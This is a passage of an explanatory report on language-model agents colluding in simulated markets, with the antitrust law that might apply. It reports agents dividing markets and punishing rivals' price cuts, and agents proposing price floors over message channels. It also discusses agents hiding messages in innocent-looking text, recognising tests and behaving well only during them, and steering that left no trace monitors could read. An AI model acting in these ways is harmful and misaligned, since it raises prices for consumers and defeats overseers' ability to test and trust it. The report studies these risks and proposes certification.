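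When a competitor cuts its price, a firm that cares only about this round's profit will usually lower its own price too, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for every 1 that the competitor cuts. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a larger cut than this as a sign of punishment, and also checked whether the original cut paid off for the firm that made it.

Tran and Yu prompted nine models to set prices, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Mistral-7B, a good example of the rest, priced about three-quarters of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. That looks collusive, but its rivals barely reacted to a cut. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which doesn't change the economics, Mistral-7B moved almost to the competitive price. Its high prices seem to have come from the specific numbers in the prompt.

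GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched a price cut in full, where a firm maximising its current profit would have followed by 0.37 of the cut. Two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices, and when Tran and Yu forced six further cuts in each, the rival matched every one. They then rebuilt one of these sessions with the same history and notes, but told the agents that only the current round's profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, about what maximising current profit would produce. The notes still contained a plan to match price cuts, so the agent followed that plan only when future profit counted. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a prompted language model can enforce high prices. However, average profit over the eight sessions was only 14 per cent above the competitive level, and the difference was not statistically significant.

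Tran and Yu also showed that one can learn little from prices and profits alone. They trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival, one that always copied the agent's last price and one that frequently undercut it. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their unit cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The agents trained against the copying rival ignored a price cut, so cutting the price was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, but this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

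Their test covers price-setting and a simulated financial market, but not the two-good game. In that game, the test could start from a fully collusive run with costs of 40 and 50, in which each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper good. The experimenter would then copy the market and force one firm in the copy to add 20 units of its rival's good for one round. That firm would gain 200, and its rival's share of that good's market would fall from 100 to 75 per cent.

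If the rival then cuts its own output towards 50, it is making room for the entrant, since 50 is its most profitable quantity when the other firm makes 20. If it starts producing the entrant's good in the copy but not in the original, that looks like retaliation. Short-run profit can't explain the difference, because the two goods have separate prices and the entry changed nothing in the entrant's home market. The test is therefore clearer in the two-good game than in a price-setting game, where a firm would respond to a price cut even if it had no intention of punishing the other firm. Retaliation with 20 units would cost the entrant 600 in one round, three times what it gained.

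A rival might also enter just because the other firm's move had drawn its attention to the possibility. Telling the agents to care only about the current round, as Tran and Yu did, would help to distinguish this from a threat that depends on the future. Their check on units could be adapted too. If demand and capacity were ten times as large, every benchmark quantity would be as well, and an agent that still made about 80 units would be following a fixed rule. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since all of Tran and Yu's work with GPT-5.2 cost $109.

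## What does it mean for antitrust law and for systems of many agents?

If two managers had behaved like the agents in the GPT-4.1 run, a US court would first ask whether they had agreed to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, applies to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Competitors break this law if they agree to divide a market, but usually not if they arrive at the same division separately, even if their customers pay just as much.

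Plaintiffs who prove that competitors agreed to divide a market have little else to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990) concerned two companies, BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, that had competed to prepare people for the Georgia bar examination. In 1980 they agreed that BRG would have Georgia and Harcourt the rest of the country. BRG's price immediately rose from $150 to more than $400. The Court found the agreement unlawful on its face. It added that such agreements are unlawful whether competitors split a market in which both do business or reserve a separate market for each.

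The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) concerned firms that stayed out of each other's markets without any known agreement. After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, the large regional companies could have entered one another's territories, but hardly did. Customers sued, arguing that the companies were passing up attractive business in neighboring territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that competing there might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right.

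The Court dismissed the case before the customers could demand internal documents. Firms in a concentrated market may recognise their shared interests and act on them. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is not in itself unlawful. The customers needed facts that suggested an agreement, but the companies had an obvious reason to stay in their own territories, since they had all been government-sanctioned monopolies and expected their neighbours to do the same. Two justices dissented, arguing that the companies should at least have had to answer the allegation.

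Lin and colleagues reason much as the telephone customers did: each firm passed up profit in a neighboring market, so something must have held it back. A court would probably not accept this as proof of an agreement, but the agents would have a weaker defense than the telephone companies in one respect. The Court said that in a traditionally unregulated industry with low barriers to entry, the same pattern could well signify an illegal agreement. The two-good game fits that description, since a firm can enter the other market in any round and pays only for what it produces. The agents would need a different innocent explanation, such as the difference in costs or the line in the prompt about making little or none of a good.

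Besides agreements, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, a firm may take part in such a practice merely by accepting sensitive information from a competitor, but nobody discloses anything in the game. According to Chambers' *Algorithmic Alignment of Prices*, cases against autonomous algorithms are likely to be difficult in the EU for a similar reason, since there would be no evidence of an agreement.

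### What could serve as evidence?

If there are no messages between the agents and no instruction to collude, a plaintiff would have to rely on the agents' notes and on the fact that both firms chose the same model. Some of the notes sound incriminating. A GPT-4.1 agent with almost no competition in product B wrote that it should "watch for competitor re-entry in B or sudden retaliation/expansion in A". Lin and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the firm was staying in one market to prevent retaliation. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent with equal costs planned to find out whether its rival was "attempting coordination or market division".

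Both sentences are from private notes, and neither agent made its rival an offer or accepted one. The notes show that an agent considered how its rival might react, which conscious parallelism allows. A lawyer would still find either sentence useful if it appeared in a manager's diary.

The shared model is weak evidence too, because two firms can easily choose a popular product separately. If they had agreed to use the same model in order to soften competition, that would itself be the agreement. Van Bael & Bellis (2023), a law firm, make a similar point about pricing tools under the European Commission's guidelines. A firm that receives a competitor's information through such a tool is liable only if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and intended to contribute to it. Subscribing to the same provider does not necessarily give it that knowledge.

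Agents that can talk leave much better evidence. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions among six language model agents, three buyers and three sellers. In each of eight rounds, they submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. The agents' only goal was to maximise profit. They could send each other messages or stay silent, and the prompts did not suggest any use for the messages.

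Sellers on every model tested used the channel to propose minimum prices or taking turns at the best trades. A Grok 4 agent wrote "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", which would divide the market by turns instead of by product. A DeepSeek R1 agent proposed a minimum price of $70 and asked whether the other sellers agreed. If another seller accepted such an offer, they would have an agreement in the ordinary sense. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, argue that prosecutors could readily act under current law if two firms' chatbots arranged a price rise by email.

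It is less certain how often the auction agents colluded. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored the conduct for illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, with o3 itself at 51 per cent. Some of the high scores are questionable. When sellers could not message each other, o3 gave a 9 to a Claude Opus 4 agent that had agreed with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. Such an agreement undermines a sealed auction, but in most markets a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is an ordinary sale.

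The contrast with the two-good game gives a firm worried about prosecution an incentive to switch off its agent's messages. If the agents then divide the market silently, customers may be no better off, and prosecutors would have no messages to use as evidence. Besides silent coordination and cartels conducted in plain language, *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists the possibility that agents could hide their messages in innocent-looking text.

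### Who would be liable?

The firm is the natural party to hold responsible, since it chose the agent and keeps the profits. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a commentary on EU law, distinguishes algorithms under human control from autonomous ones. A firm can be responsible for what the first kind does, but whether it is responsible for the second kind is open to challenge. Lin and colleagues note that firms may not anticipate, or even understand, their agents' potential to collude.

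Even if a court treated every decision of the agent as the firm's own, the firm would only have chosen independently to stay out of a market, which is lawful. The model's developer is an even less likely defendant, because it sold the same product to both firms without passing information between them. Under current federal law, probably nobody would be liable.

In earlier cases, prosecutors could point to a human scheme or allege pooled data, but the two-good game has neither. *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law* describes the first price-fixing schemes that used algorithms as fairly low-tech and run by the sellers themselves. In one, buyers overpaid for Justin Bieber posters. More recently, as HGAR's *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools* reports, the US Department of Justice and several states sued the software company RealPage and major landlords, alleging that the landlords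 used RealPage's software to share non-public data and align rents. In March 2024 the department and the FTC also warned, in a statement quoted by Jain and Kiran, that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws".

### Do the new state laws reach a decision not to sell?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or "commercial term". Commercial terms include a product's availability and the quantity produced, so the law extends to an agent that decides what not to sell. Two firms that both use GPT-4.1 are arguably using a common method. It is less clear whether their agents use competitor data, because the agents see none directly and have to infer their rival's output.

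The law would still not cover the agents' conduct in the game. Using or distributing such an algorithm is unlawful only as part of a contract or conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may add little to what California already prohibited. If there were a conspiracy, a developer could also be liable, since "distribute" includes licensing an algorithm or providing access to it.

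The law also changes what a complaint must contain. Plaintiffs have to make a conspiracy plausible, but they need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal rule. The actual difference may be smaller, because in *Twombly* the Supreme Court also required plausibility in a complaint and reserved the stricter requirement for later stages. Still, a plaintiff whose complaint survives can demand the firms' prompts and their agents' notes.

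New York goes further, but only for housing. Its law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two owners or managers, analyses them and recommends terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows the recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof of an actual one. The recommendations can concern occupancy levels as well as rents, which matters because a landlord can also push up rents by leaving flats empty, another way of deciding what not to sell. But an agent that saw only a market price and its own share would probably not be collecting data from two owners.

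### Should agents need a certificate?

Riemer and colleagues propose testing the agents instead of looking for an agreement. Firms that want AI agents to make market decisions would first have to show, in realistic simulations, that the agents compete. Riemer and colleagues support this proposal with experiments in the price-setting market of Calvano and colleagues, mainly using a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of the model played 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price, and each result is an average over 20 runs. The last column gives profit as a share of the possible gain from collusion.

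| Condition | Average price | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 100% |
| Told to maximise profit | 1.67 | 44% |
| Also told to avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% |
| Also given a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 1% |
| Fined by a second agent | 1.64 | 39% |
| Internal steering towards competition | 1.49 | 1% |

Telling the agents not to collude reduced their profits but raised prices, which hurt both firms and customers. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to confusion in a small model, and found that similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4. The results are therefore better evidence for testing each model than for a general claim that agents collude even when told not to. An examiner also can't rely on profits alone, because the agents given the definition of a cartel earned competitive profits while charging more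 than a monopolist would.

Internal steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes. Riemer and colleagues derived the pattern from rounds that had led to more or less collusive outcomes. Depending on the pattern's direction and strength, the agents captured between 1 and 78 per cent of the possible gain, but their written reasoning gave no sign of the change. When the researchers asked a model how likely the reasoning was to be collusive, its average answer stayed between 32 and 34 per cent, and a panel of seven models did no better. Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators should judge agents by what they do. But steering may merely have made the agents prefer higher prices, without any plan to punish a rival, in which case the judges had no collusive reasoning to find. Tran and Yu showed that high profits alone don't establish such a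 plan.

Changing an agent's prompt or retraining its model would void its certificate. This strictness seems justified, because the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* reports that even the choice between English and Portuguese changed the results of one pricing simulation. Examiners would keep the tests secret, replace them often, and pair each agent with copies of itself and with known competitive and collusive strategies. An agent might still recognise a test and behave well only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions only then. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of such recognition in the model's internal activity.

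The measure of collusion would also need to change for a market with two goods. If costs were 40 and 50, firms that specialised completely without cutting total output would capture 75 per cent of the possible gain and so fail the test, even though customers would lose nothing. Examiners should use consumer surplus instead.

Critics can fairly ask why an agent should need permission for something that a manager may lawfully do. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain and courts can't verify it. The Supreme Court gave a version of the second reason in *Twombly*, where it said that parallel conduct fits independent business strategy as well as it fits conspiracy. With agents, examiners could resolve this ambiguity by copying the market and forcing a rival to enter the copy, which nobody can do with managers.

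Others argue that courts can already infer agreements from circumstantial evidence, or could judge firms by the effects of their conduct. Riemer and colleagues answer that prices may be high and market shares stable for innocent reasons, so regulators would either miss collusion or punish lawful firms. Keppo and colleagues put more weight on effects, since high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them. That is a good argument for regulating the agents in advance, but a cartel case still requires an agreement.

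### Harm that arises between agents

An examiner who looked at only one firm in the GPT-4.1 run would find little wrong. The agent produced close to the best quantity for a firm with no competitor, and it did what its owner asked without deceiving anyone or breaking a rule. The harm to consumers appears only in the market as a whole, so developers can miss it when they test a model alone, as they often do.

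*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among interacting agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they want the same thing. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because they want different things. In collusion, they cooperate when others would prefer that they didn't. If the GPT-4.1 agents were cooperating at all, their behavior counts as collusion. Lee's Gemini agents sometimes kept prices too high for their own good, which looks more like miscoordination that also hurt customers.

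Remedies for one safety problem can worsen another. Training agents to anticipate each other and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it could also make them better at colluding. Developers cannot rely on written rules or a variety of models to prevent collusion, since only fines made much difference in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

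### Is the game a realistic scenario?

Lin and colleagues ask for only one realistic scenario of collusion, but it is debatable whether their game is realistic. Demand never changes, no third firm enters, and each agent learns its exact market share after every round. Lin and colleagues list the restriction to two firms and two products as one of the study's limitations, and expect direct division to be more complex with more firms or products.

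Riemer and colleagues think that simple simulations are more likely to understate the danger than overstate it, because real markets often have predictable seasons, steady demand and the same competitors year after year, which help firms to collude. In their experiments, added noise made collusion worse, if anything. Neither side has tested the two-good game under such conditions. Markets with two main suppliers exist, though, so having only two firms doesn't by itself make the game unrealistic.

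The game is less realistic about what happens inside a firm. Nobody checks on the agent during the 50 rounds. A real manager would notice the firm abandoning half its product range much sooner than a gradual price rise of a few per cent, and would want to know why. The agent could reasonably answer that the other product costs more to make. If the manager accepted that, the firm would have made an ordinary business decision, perhaps with emails and meetings that a court could examine later.

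There is little public evidence of language model agents making such decisions in real markets. Jain and Kiran, software engineers at Walmart Global Tech and PayPal who write in a personal capacity, report that companies use language models to manage inventory and adjust prices, but they name no company. They also cite an estimate that more than 65 per cent of organisations use generative AI, but this includes use for any business function, even drafting emails. The field evidence that Lin and colleagues cite, from German petrol stations, is a reason to take algorithmic pricing seriously, but it concerns conventional pricing software rather than language models, and it does not involve firms that each gave up a product.
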